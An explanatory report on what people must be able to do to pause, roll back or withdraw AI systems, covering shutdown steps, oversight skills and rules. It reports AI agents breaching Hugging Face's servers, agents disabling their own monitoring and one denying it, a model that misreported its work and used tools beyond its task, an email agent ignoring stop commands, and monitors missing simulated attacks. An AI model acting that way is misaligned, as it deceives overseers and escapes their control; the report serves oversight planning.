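# Pausing, rolling back or removing AI: what each option requires people to be able to do

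## What does it mean to reverse delegation to AI, and which skills does it call on?

In May 2026, the coffee chain Starbucks retired an AI app that had counted milk and other drink ingredients in its North American stores for nine months, Cunningham reported for Reuters. Staff went back to counting those items the way they count the rest of the stock.

Delegation to AI means handing a task or decision to an AI system so that people no longer routinely do it themselves. Reversing it means halting or undoing that handover. Researchers in AI governance ask how a company or a state could recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. Researchers in human factors, who study how people work with machines, have studied pilots and plant operators using older kinds of automation for half a century. Reasons for reversal range from a tool that miscounts to a political decision to slow down. Managers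 can make the decision in an afternoon, but they need a fallback by the next morning. The fallback may be to have people do the work, to use a simpler system, or to leave it undone.

There are four ways to reverse delegation to AI. The mildest is a pause, in which an organisation or a society introduces no new AI systems or uses but lets existing ones continue. Whether a usage cap counts as a pause depends on its level. A firm that caps staff queries at today's number has more or less paused, but if it halves that number, people must take over the other half of the work, and the firm has begun to remove some AI use from every area.

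A rollback replaces the current model with an earlier or weaker one that keeps doing the work. Changing suppliers, which the Pentagon took on when it removed Anthropic's model Claude, has the same effect if the new model is weaker. The new model could also be just as good but unfamiliar. In both cases, staff have to learn what different mistakes it makes.

Selective removal means people take over some functions from AI while it continues to perform others. Starbucks retired one AI agent but has other AI tools in its stores, including one that puts orders in sequence and one that gives baristas recipes and helps them fix machines (Rogelberg, 2026, *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*). Keeping AI only as an adviser is harder to classify. The news site Michigan Advance reported that the state's benefits agency uses AI to help read cases while eligibility staff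 remain responsible for every decision. Michigan reached this arrangement by adding AI, but another agency might reach it by scaling back full automation. People would then be performing the function again if caseworkers opened each file and formed their own view, but the tool would still be performing most of it if they signed after reading only what it had picked out.

Full withdrawal ends the use of AI in all functions of an organisation, a sector or a society. Exemptions make it harder to say whether a withdrawal is full. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical incident in which an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a small list of essential users. This is a full withdrawal for most customers but closer to a selective removal for society as a whole. It is an odd selective removal because AI stays in the functions that people can least do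 without.

### What a developer can switch off

O'Brien and colleagues wrote a contingency plan for the companies that build the most capable models, to use if a model proves dangerous after release. They sort the available measures into five groups. These groups correspond only loosely to the four reversal options, because they describe what a developer does to its customers' access, while the options describe what happens to the work.

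| Group | What the developer does | Nearest reversal option |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocks certain users, or admits only those on a list | Pause, if the list holds only present users |
| Limits on frequency | Caps calls, prompts, end users or applications | Pause, if the cap on users or applications equals the present number |
| Limits on capabilities | Shortens the text a model can take in, filters outputs, bars retraining by users, limits autonomy | Close to rollback: the same model, made weaker |
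| Limits on use cases | Bars high-stakes applications, narrows the model to one application, cuts off its tools | Selective removal |
| Shutdown | Pulls the model from the market, cuts its power, destroys it, forbids its return until an independent review | Full withdrawal, if no other model takes over |

The scheme has no separate row for rollback in the strict sense. It lists rollback as a fallback for customers who would suffer if the service stopped, alongside non-AI software and human operators. In one example from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer discovers that its model helps people design pathogens. The developer keeps the current model available to safety-critical users and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the fault. They also warn that a developer may have to withdraw earlier versions too, when it cannot tell whether reverting to them would solve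 the problem.

The moratorium in the last group resembles a pause, but it governs the return of a model that the developer has already withdrawn. A pause does not affect systems that are already running.

The ban on high-stakes applications is the clearest match with selective removal. O'Brien and colleagues define these applications as those where the failure or removal of the model could do significant harm, and they give self-driving cars as the example. A ban imposed after the model is already in use therefore removes it from functions where removal is hazardous. In another of their hypothetical incidents, the developer instead exempts emergency services and energy companies from a new limit. The two policies are compatible if the ban comes before anyone depends on the model and the exemption covers customers who already do.

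The same measure can therefore affect customers differently. When a developer shuts a model down, a customer with a second, weaker supplier rolls back to that supplier's model, a customer with trained staff returns to manual work, and a customer with neither has to stop. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues want developers to require fallbacks by contract, especially in critical infrastructure. They point out that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on them. They expect later shutdowns to be harder because more products will depend on the models.

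All of this assumes that the developer controls access, usually because customers reach the model over an interface that the developer runs. Open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, fall outside the scheme, as do stolen models. O'Brien and colleagues call the scheme's restrictions largely unenforceable for open-weight models, but they think the owners of large data centres, where most large deployments run, could sometimes find and stop a harmful system even when its developer cannot. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can still pause, roll back or withdraw it. Rollback may even be easier, since no supplier can take the old version away. But the organisation's own people have to know how to do these things, because nobody else can do them on its behalf.

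### Three competences and how to test them

Manual competence is the ability to do a task to the required standard without AI. The test is to remove the AI for a sample of ordinary work and score the results. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, calls the result withdrawal performance and describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues that shows why it can't be judged from work done with AI. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 interface did better while they had it, but worse than a control group after they lost it. A tutoring version of the same model, with guidance informed by teachers, largely avoided this decline.

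The scoring needs a fixed standard. Heydari shows that the gap between assisted and unaided performance, which many organisations would naturally use to measure the benefit of AI, can widen even when both decline. If assisted performance falls from 90 to 85 and unaided performance falls from 80 to 70, the gap grows from 10 points to 15. The AI then appears to have become more valuable, although the organisation now does worse with it and much worse without it.

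An employer can also keep delegating to AI and hire people who can do the work manually. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reports that Ford wanted veterans to mentor younger workers and help the company get more out of AI.

Oversight competence is the ability to tell when an AI system's output or conduct is wrong, and to correct it. To test it, the tester plants known errors among the system's outputs and counts how many the overseer finds and repairs. The count should include correct outputs that the overseer rejects, since a person who rejects everything would otherwise get full marks. A low score has two possible causes. People may still be able to check but do it less, because checking catches fewer errors as a system becomes more reliable, or they may have lost the ability. To tell the two apart, Heydari suggests testing under standard conditions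 with good incentives, because extra pay or responsibility may fix the first, while only practice or retraining fixes the second.

Overseers need to know the job. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), they also need technical knowledge of how models behave and go wrong, which a good caseworker or radiologist may not have. The EU's AI Act obliges organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that the Act does not specify how those people should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they would be competent during a period when the AI is unavailable.

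Shutdown competence is the ability to stop an AI system, bring what it was running to a safe state, and keep it stopped. An organisation can test this with a drill at an inconvenient hour, asking whoever is on duty to stop the system and recording how long it takes, what state the work is in afterwards, and whether anything has restarted by the next day. The drill also tests whether that person has the authority to act. In the night-time incident that O'Brien and colleagues imagine, the chief executive and the head of security are asleep, and the leader of the security team shuts the model down because a written plan permits it. An equally skilled engineer without that permission would have had to wait until morning.

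A person can have one of these competences and lack another. Willison's weblog (2026) reproduces an account by Summer Yue, alignment director at Meta AI, who had connected an AI agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her inbox in bulk. Yue saw at once that this was wrong, so her oversight was sound, but she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it, where she ended it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent had lost her instruction during compaction, when an agent condenses its earlier record to save space, and it continued despite repeated commands to stop. If the computer had been in a data centre in another city, noticing the error would have helped her little.

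Heydari gives this separation a general form. Human capability, on this account, is a vector, a list of separate quantities rather than a single score:

h = (execution, oversight, exploration, framing)

Execution corresponds to manual competence, exploration is the search for alternatives, and framing is deciding what the problem is. Shutdown is not on the list, so this report has to add it. One part can weaken while another improves, since a person who delegates a task may get less practice at doing it but become better at supervising it. Heydari argues from a theoretical framework and other researchers' experiments, which are enough to show that the parts can change separately, but not how often they do. Whether oversight can last once manual skill is gone is disputed.

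People with the same unaided score can still differ in ways that matter when they work with an AI. Heydari constructs a case in which two learning histories both leave people with 68% unaided accuracy, but one leaves them better at the cases the AI gets wrong. The better way to divide work with that particular AI differs between the two groups, even though a manual test would not tell them apart.

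### The competence bar

Each reversal option works only if people can meet a minimum standard, called its competence bar. The bar has four measures: how skilled people must be, what range of functions they must cover, how much work they must handle and how fast they must do it.

Level is the standard that people must reach, including on the job's hardest cases. Range is the number of different functions in which they must reach it. The Starbucks case required little of either. Counting cartons takes little training, the change affected only one kind of task, and staff had kept counting other stock throughout. Oversight was also easy, because staff could check the app's count against the shelf. Carl Addison, a shift supervisor, told Rogelberg that the app started off inaccurate and got worse, and that when it counted too much of a product, the store received too little of it.

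How much work people can take back from an AI system depends on their number as much as their skill. Suppose the system decides 1,000 benefit claims a day and a trained caseworker can decide 20. Replacing the system completely would take 50 caseworkers. If the office had kept only ten, all ten could pass every test of deciding claims by hand, and 800 claims would still be left undecided each day.

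Speed covers both how soon people must take over and how fast they must then work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses it in industrial plants controlled by computers, though not by modern AI. Operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before they were due to take over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring an automated plant and must take over at once lacks that feel and has to make decisions with very little information. Bainbridge concluded that only a reliable automatic response can handle a failure that unfolds within seconds, and that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

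A shortfall on any one measure is enough to make an option unworkable. For example, a reserve of highly skilled experts does not help with a fast failure if they act too slowly.

### Bainbridge's irony

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote the paper about the operators who remain in the control room after automation. Designers regard operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can, which leaves operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The irony of automation is that taking over requires more skill than ordinary running did, because something is usually already wrong with the process, but operators have spent long stretches watching and have had no practice.

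Bainbridge described separately how operators lose manual and cognitive skills. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, in a few actions. Without practice, operators judge the timing and size of their adjustments less precisely, and may set the process swinging around its target. They then cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction a minute earlier. Their ability to diagnose faults also suffers, because people readily retrieve only knowledge they use often. They build the knowledge needed for diagnosis by acting and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching without practical exercises does not replace that experience.

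Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them write down the readings does not help much, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Another problem bears directly on oversight of AI. If the computer is there because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person cannot check each decision as it is made. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and Bainbridge called even that impossible where designers brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate.

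Bainbridge's paper recommends that operators practise at the controls for a short period in each shift or, failing that, on a simulator. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies. Perversely, the automatic systems that fail least often may need the most spending on training. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the night operators took over the controls themselves unless managers stayed on site, and so got the practice that the design had taken from them.

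*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends the irony to AI agents and argues that the act of overseeing itself wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Heydari's framework does not support so strong a claim, because it allows that a supervisor may also gain expertise from supervising. Which of these happens probably depends on whether the supervisor still does some of the work and learns how each judgement turned out. Bainbridge thought both conditions were necessary for maintaining process knowledge.

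How long an organisation waits before reversing also matters. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills. Starbucks reversed after nine months, and its staff had never stopped counting. If an organisation waited until most of its staff had joined after AI took over the work, they would have to learn the job for the first time.

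## What must people be able to do to stop an AI system safely?

Every reversal option except a pause begins with stopping an AI system that is already running. Starbucks could do this easily because ending the count didn't affect the milk. Stopping a system is harder when it is driving a car or running on hundreds of machines in several data centres.

Stopping an AI system safely takes six steps, and the skills they require are usually spread across different organisations. The developer trained the model, the deployer uses it in its own work, and the cloud provider owns the computers it runs on. The operator is the person on duty when something goes wrong.

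| Step | What someone must be able to do | Who usually holds the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | Tell abnormal behaviour from normal, in the logs or in the work itself | Operator for the work, developer for the model |
| Decide who may act | Judge an uncertain alarm quickly, with authority to act on it | Whoever the developer or deployer named in advance |
| Cut the system off | Find every route by which the system runs or acts, and close it | Developer for the model, deployer for accounts and passwords, cloud provider for machines |
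| Reach a safe state | Take over or wind down whatever the system was running | Operator |
| Confirm that it has stopped | Check against evidence that the system could not have altered | Engineers at the deployer or cloud provider |
| Keep it stopped | Prevent restarts, and judge when the system may return | Developer and deployer, sometimes a regulator |

Reaching a safe state depends most on understanding the work the AI was doing. The other steps depend more on knowing the software and having permission to act. An organisation with excellent engineers can therefore still cause harm when it shuts the system down, if they don't understand that work.

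### Noticing the fault and deciding who may act

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. OpenAI's on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Another team had seen an agent using the same board a month earlier.

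The alarm worked, and people read it and made a decision, but they misjudged what it meant. People's ability to shut down a system therefore depends partly on their ability to oversee it, since nobody stops a system that seems to be behaving acceptably.

OpenAI has since made pausing the default when staff are unsure. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff now need a reason to let an evaluation continue, rather than a reason to stop it as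 they did in June, so a person who does not fully understand an alert can still do the right thing.

This arrangement interrupts work and requires extra computing. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. The process is also slow by software standards. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first concerning sign. With another 30 minutes for the decision, an agent could run for an hour before anyone pauses it.

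According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI wants to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems. That would help with the very fast failures that worried Bainbridge. OpenAI also told Axios that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But staff had received an alert in June, weeks before the breach, and let the run continue, so an earlier page would have helped mainly because of the new rule about what to do when in doubt.

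Automatic shutdown cannot respond to faults that the detectors miss. In a test reported in its publication on Claude Opus 4.6, one of its earlier models, Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks against its own monitoring, ten times each. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time, 12 some of the time and 20 never. People have to catch some of what monitoring misses, and they may be people outside the security team who notice that the work has started to come out wrong.

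Many large companies already have a security operations centre, a team that watches their computer systems around the clock. O'Brien and colleagues propose making such a team responsible for AI shutdowns. They add that its analysts cannot set the alarms without developers and users who know the application and can tell them what normal looks like. They also want manual triggers alongside automatic ones, in case the automatic thresholds fail or the decision needs careful thought.

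### Cutting the system off

Summer Yue stopped her runaway email agent by getting to the one computer that ran it. Large systems run across many computers, so, as Axios puts it, there is no single plug to pull. The developer can refuse requests to the model, and the cloud provider can cut power to the machines. The deployer can cancel the passwords and access keys that let an agent act on other systems.

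Salesforce's software unit MuleSoft sells a tool called Agent Kill Switch for cancelling an agent's access. An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the tool then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Choosing among these is hard for the operator because a narrow halt may leave the harmful activity running, while a wide one stops a lot of useful work.

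O'Brien and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how much a person has to know to choose well. Attackers use a leaked model to defeat the filters on a more capable one, which starts giving out dangerous biological information. The more capable model's developer considers keeping the service open for trusted customers, but cuts off everyone because the leaked model is good enough at hacking to help attackers break into those customers' accounts. Someone who knew only the developer's own product would probably have kept the service open for trusted customers.

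After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped runs of its most capable models in its research clusters if those runs could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. To decide which systems to stop based on what they can do, an organisation needs an up-to-date record of which systems it runs and what each can reach. Someone has to compile this record before an emergency, but the work is dull and nobody will notice the record is missing until they need it.

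### Halting is not the same as reaching a safe state

Nuclear reactors show the difference clearly, although their automation is not modern AI. In an emergency shutdown, control rods enter the core and end the chain reaction within seconds. But radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying and giving off heat, at first about 6 or 7% of what the reactor produced at full power. For a reactor that generates 3,000 megawatts of heat, this is around 200 megawatts just after shutdown and about 15 a day later, so operators must keep cooling the core long after the chain reaction ends. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

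A stop should bring an automated vehicle to a "minimal risk condition". SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the level of automation, either the person in the vehicle or the system achieves this condition. The vehicle may pull off the road or stop in its lane. Because the definition concerns the risk of a crash, a car stopped in a traffic lane can meet it while blocking an ambulance.

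That is roughly what happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, with cars that do run on modern AI. A substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city and darkened its traffic signals. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car will sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive (2025) that these requests overwhelmed its ability to respond. The company also said that its cars got through 7,000 dark signals, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Each confirmation takes little skill, but Waymo could not respond to enough requests when a whole fleet needed help at once.

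According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's fleet in the city at about 1,000, so the SFCTA figure may count some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and the city's first responders handled at least two of those retrievals. Robotaxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

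The surge also slowed Waymo's emergency hotline, so first responders could not get quick answers. In one case the company took almost an hour to respond to the city. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo agreed with officials that it relied too much on first responders to move its cars. It declined to say how many remote operators it has for each car, so the city cannot tell whether the company could cope with another blackout.

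Waymo eventually carried out a proper shutdown. It told the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Since then, it has been training hotline dispatchers better, which adds to what people can do. It has also changed the software so that cars hesitate less when crossing junctions where the traffic lights are out. If this software change works, remote staff will get fewer requests, but only because Waymo has delegated more of the decision to the cars.

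Each function an AI performs has its own safe state, which someone has to define before the AI is stopped. When an office stops an AI that decides benefit claims, it needs a list of the claims still undecided. An agent that halts halfway through moving records between two databases may leave both unusable, so an engineer has to finish the move or undo it. Some functions, such as balancing supply and demand on a power grid, can't safely stop, so a fallback has to take over before anyone shuts off the AI.

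### Confirming the stop and keeping it in force

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened their own monitoring, and that one of the agents then falsely denied it. People checking that an agent has stopped therefore cannot rely on its word or on a monitor it can change. Better evidence comes from records the agent cannot reach, such as the cloud provider's data on which machines are busy and what they are sending over the network. Reading these records requires an infrastructure engineer, and a small deployer may have to get one from its cloud provider at short notice.

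A stopped system can also restart for ordinary reasons. Software that companies use to relaunch crashed programs may treat a deliberate stop as a crash. Scheduled tasks can start the system again overnight. A colleague who did not hear about the incident, or who has a deadline, may switch it back on. Preventing this takes technical blocks, but someone must also tell every team that uses the system to keep it off, and have the authority to refuse requests to restart it.

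Deciding when a system may return takes longer than all the other steps. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed each piece of its paused research work to judge whether it could safely resume. Some work restarted under new controls, while other work needed changes first. By mid-August, many runs of Astra, the model it was then preparing, were still waiting to move to more secure computing environments, and the company was moving safety research first. This kind of review requires people who understand what caused the failure. An organisation without them has to either trust the supplier's assurance that the fault is gone or leave the system off.

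### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that put high-risk AI systems on the market, to design each system so that a human overseer can use a stop button or similar procedure to make it "come to a halt in a safe state". Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits and spot anomalies, among other things. The article does not require anyone to practise stopping the system, or to know how to run the work once it has halted.

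None of this is binding yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules that were due to apply from 2 August 2026. It did so in an amending regulation published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). According to the trade federation Leaseurope, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products.

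In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Its item Manage 2.4 recommends that organisations have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" an AI system whose performance or results don't match its intended use. It also recommends that they assign responsibilities and make sure people understand them. This covers who may act, but the item doesn't name any skills or describe a safe state, though "supersede" implies that something else takes over the work.

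The EU's 2017 rules for algorithmic trading, which also cover automation that isn't modern AI, are much more specific about people. An investment firm must have a "kill functionality" that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any trading venue. It must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from, so that it can cancel only the orders it needs to. The firm also needs enough staff with technical knowledge of its trading systems. Its compliance staff must have a general understanding of the algorithms and, at all times, either access to the kill function or direct contact with someone who has it. Cancelling orders halts the trading, but the firm still owns whatever the algorithm has already bought, and a trader has to decide what to do with it.

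No American law requires AI developers to be able to intervene when a system misbehaves, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The press release also objects that the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut down two of Anthropic's models. The bill, introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. These thresholds would partly settle who decides to stop a system. Because the government could act only after a serious incident, the developer's staff would remain responsible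 for any earlier stop.

Other rules concentrate on reporting, and Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) compare several of them in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. California gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models allows two days when an incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. A company could meet all these deadlines while the system was still running. China's 2025 guidelines for generative AI services go further by setting out four levels of severity and a response phase after monitoring and early warning, but they are guidance, and Zhang and colleagues think much of the technical detail is still missing.

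### When software commands cannot be trusted

The steps so far assume that the system stops once the right person sends the right command. If it doesn't, there is little research to draw on. Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that there is extensive work on preventing a loss of control, but very little on what to do afterwards. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They recommend that developers write down who escalates what to whom, and rehearse the procedure regularly.

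RAND also ran an exercise four times in which officials and analysts played the US president's senior security advisers (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the advisers learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls and that have spread around the world.

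In every run, the participants wanted to shut down the systems most at risk and leave the rest running, but they doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were vulnerable or what to unplug first. They would have needed help from the companies that make and run the equipment, some of them abroad. Some participants suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines, since a command sent over the network might not work on a compromised system. In one run, participants pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the phone and data networks too, so the people carrying out the shutdown would need another way to talk to each other.

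One engineer can stop a thousand machines from a console, but if each machine has a physical switch, people on site must know where the switches are and what state a machine should be in before they throw its switch. The participants also wanted manual backups and backup systems for critical infrastructure. If those backups rely on people, the operators must also be able to perform many functions manually at the same time.

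The Center for New American Security, a think tank, proposed another approach in 2024. Axios describes its design for AI chips that run only with a valid authorisation. If the authorisation lapsed, a system would lose its computing power, so nobody would have to reach each machine in time. But the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to build the mechanism into all of those chips, and engineers would have to make today's versions of it harder to tamper with.

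The most extreme measures include a global internet shutdown and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that disables electronics over a wide area. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines these preliminarily as last resorts. An internet shutdown would also cut off many of the people trying to coordinate the response.

The RAND exercises are weak evidence about what would work. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation, and all four used essentially the same invented scenario, in which the agents had already spread by the second half. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts and the rest were current or former officials. Nobody tried to switch anything off, so the exercises show only what participants believe the government lacks. That is useful for planning, but an engineer at a power company might know of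 switches that the participants did not. In the real incident of July 2026, OpenAI was still able to halt the work in its own clusters.

A single organisation can test itself more directly by repeating its shutdown drill without the usual control screen and office chat system, to see whether the person on duty knows whom to phone and which machine to walk to.

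## What does a pause on new deployments require?

A pause on new deployments returns no work to people, so at first it requires almost no ability to work without AI. If a hospital stops buying AI tools, its doctors keep working as before with the tools they already have. The exception is an organisation that has already prepared to hand over more work to AI. For example, a benefits office that let caseworkers go in March because a new system was due in April will need them back if the pause begins before the system is deployed.

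Someone has to decide what counts as a new deployment. This is easy for a purchase but much harder for a general-purpose chatbot that every employee already has, because an employee can give it a new kind of task without asking anyone. The organisation therefore has to record what people use each system for, in addition to the list of running systems it needs for a shutdown. It also needs people who can oversee the AI that keeps running, and people who can judge when the pause may end.

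### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was meant to power ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and to handle more demanding tasks with less human help (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). In testing, it was less lazy than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but more deceptive, and it sometimes misreported what it had done. It also used outside tools and services beyond the scope of its task without asking permission (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

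These two faults are worse together, because a user can correct an agent that oversteps and admits it but may never find out about one that oversteps and misreports what it did. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, similarly said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that effective oversight becomes much harder without an accurate account of what a system did.

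OpenAI did its own assessment of the model. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a group of company leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Barez welcomed the cancellation but wanted independent oversight of such choices. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's in London, also supported it. He added that the information released so far did not show how likely the model was to cause harm, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI's standard was strict or lenient.

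OpenAI had paused one model, but customers kept everything they already had, including GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, and its sister models Sol and Luna. New customers could still sign up, existing ones could still find new uses, and AI kept spreading through OpenAI's customers' work.

After the cancellation of a more deceptive model, overseeing the one that stayed in service, GPT-6 Astra, was still demanding. It is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI considers it better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. But InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for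 Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the company also found a substantial decline in how well people can monitor the model through its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.

A pause can give overseers time to close gaps in their monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face a week after it happened. Until then, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It closed much of that gap in August, while it was holding back some training and the release of GPT-6 Astra.

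### Promises to stop

Many developers have said in advance when they would halt. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the research organisation METR compared the published safety policies of 12 companies. Eight companies set conditions for halting deployment and seven for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 set both, while Cohere, xAI and Nvidia set neither.

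The usual condition is that the company stops deployment if a dangerous capability emerges before suitable protections are in place. Applying it requires people who can detect the capability, because a company that tests weakly may cross its own threshold without noticing. Only seven of the 12 policies included an intention to test models in a way that draws out their full abilities. The policy of the South Korean company Naver included a condition for halting deployment but not this intention.

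These conditions mostly concern what a model is able to do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it tended to behave, so a policy based only on capability thresholds might not have stopped it. OpenAI had said in August that it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework.

Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development when a model reached the Critical threshold, so that the company could work out further protections. That August, OpenAI acted on this commitment. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to deploy. It was the first time the company had paused any development over safety.

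Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it dropped that commitment when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It argued that the world might become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections. In August, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

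OpenAI's experience provides little evidence of how much a developer loses by stopping alone, because its training pause was short and it released GPT-6 Astra less than a month after announcing that the model might be Critical. A year-long pause would be a much better test of Anthropic's worry. Shared rules would weaken that worry, since rivals would have to stop too. Lehane (2026) called for common standards on when development should slow or stop, writing on OpenAI's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Such standards would need assessors outside the companies who understand the models well enough to apply them.

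### Judging when the pause may end

A pause can end on a date or when somebody is satisfied with the evidence. OpenAI used both in August. The training pause lasted two weeks, but the company kept its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller ones to gather more evidence of alignment. Waiting for evidence requires more of people, because they have to decide how much evidence is enough, ideally before they see it and before the delay becomes expensive.

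OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, which engineers in other safety-critical industries already use. OpenAI treats this as a goal to work towards, and doubts that developers can yet make the argument as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

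The tests themselves can mislead. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and explains where each falls short. For example, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Barez warns that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem, so assessors need evidence from outside those tests. Baronchelli adds that testing agents individually cannot always predict how they will behave as a group.

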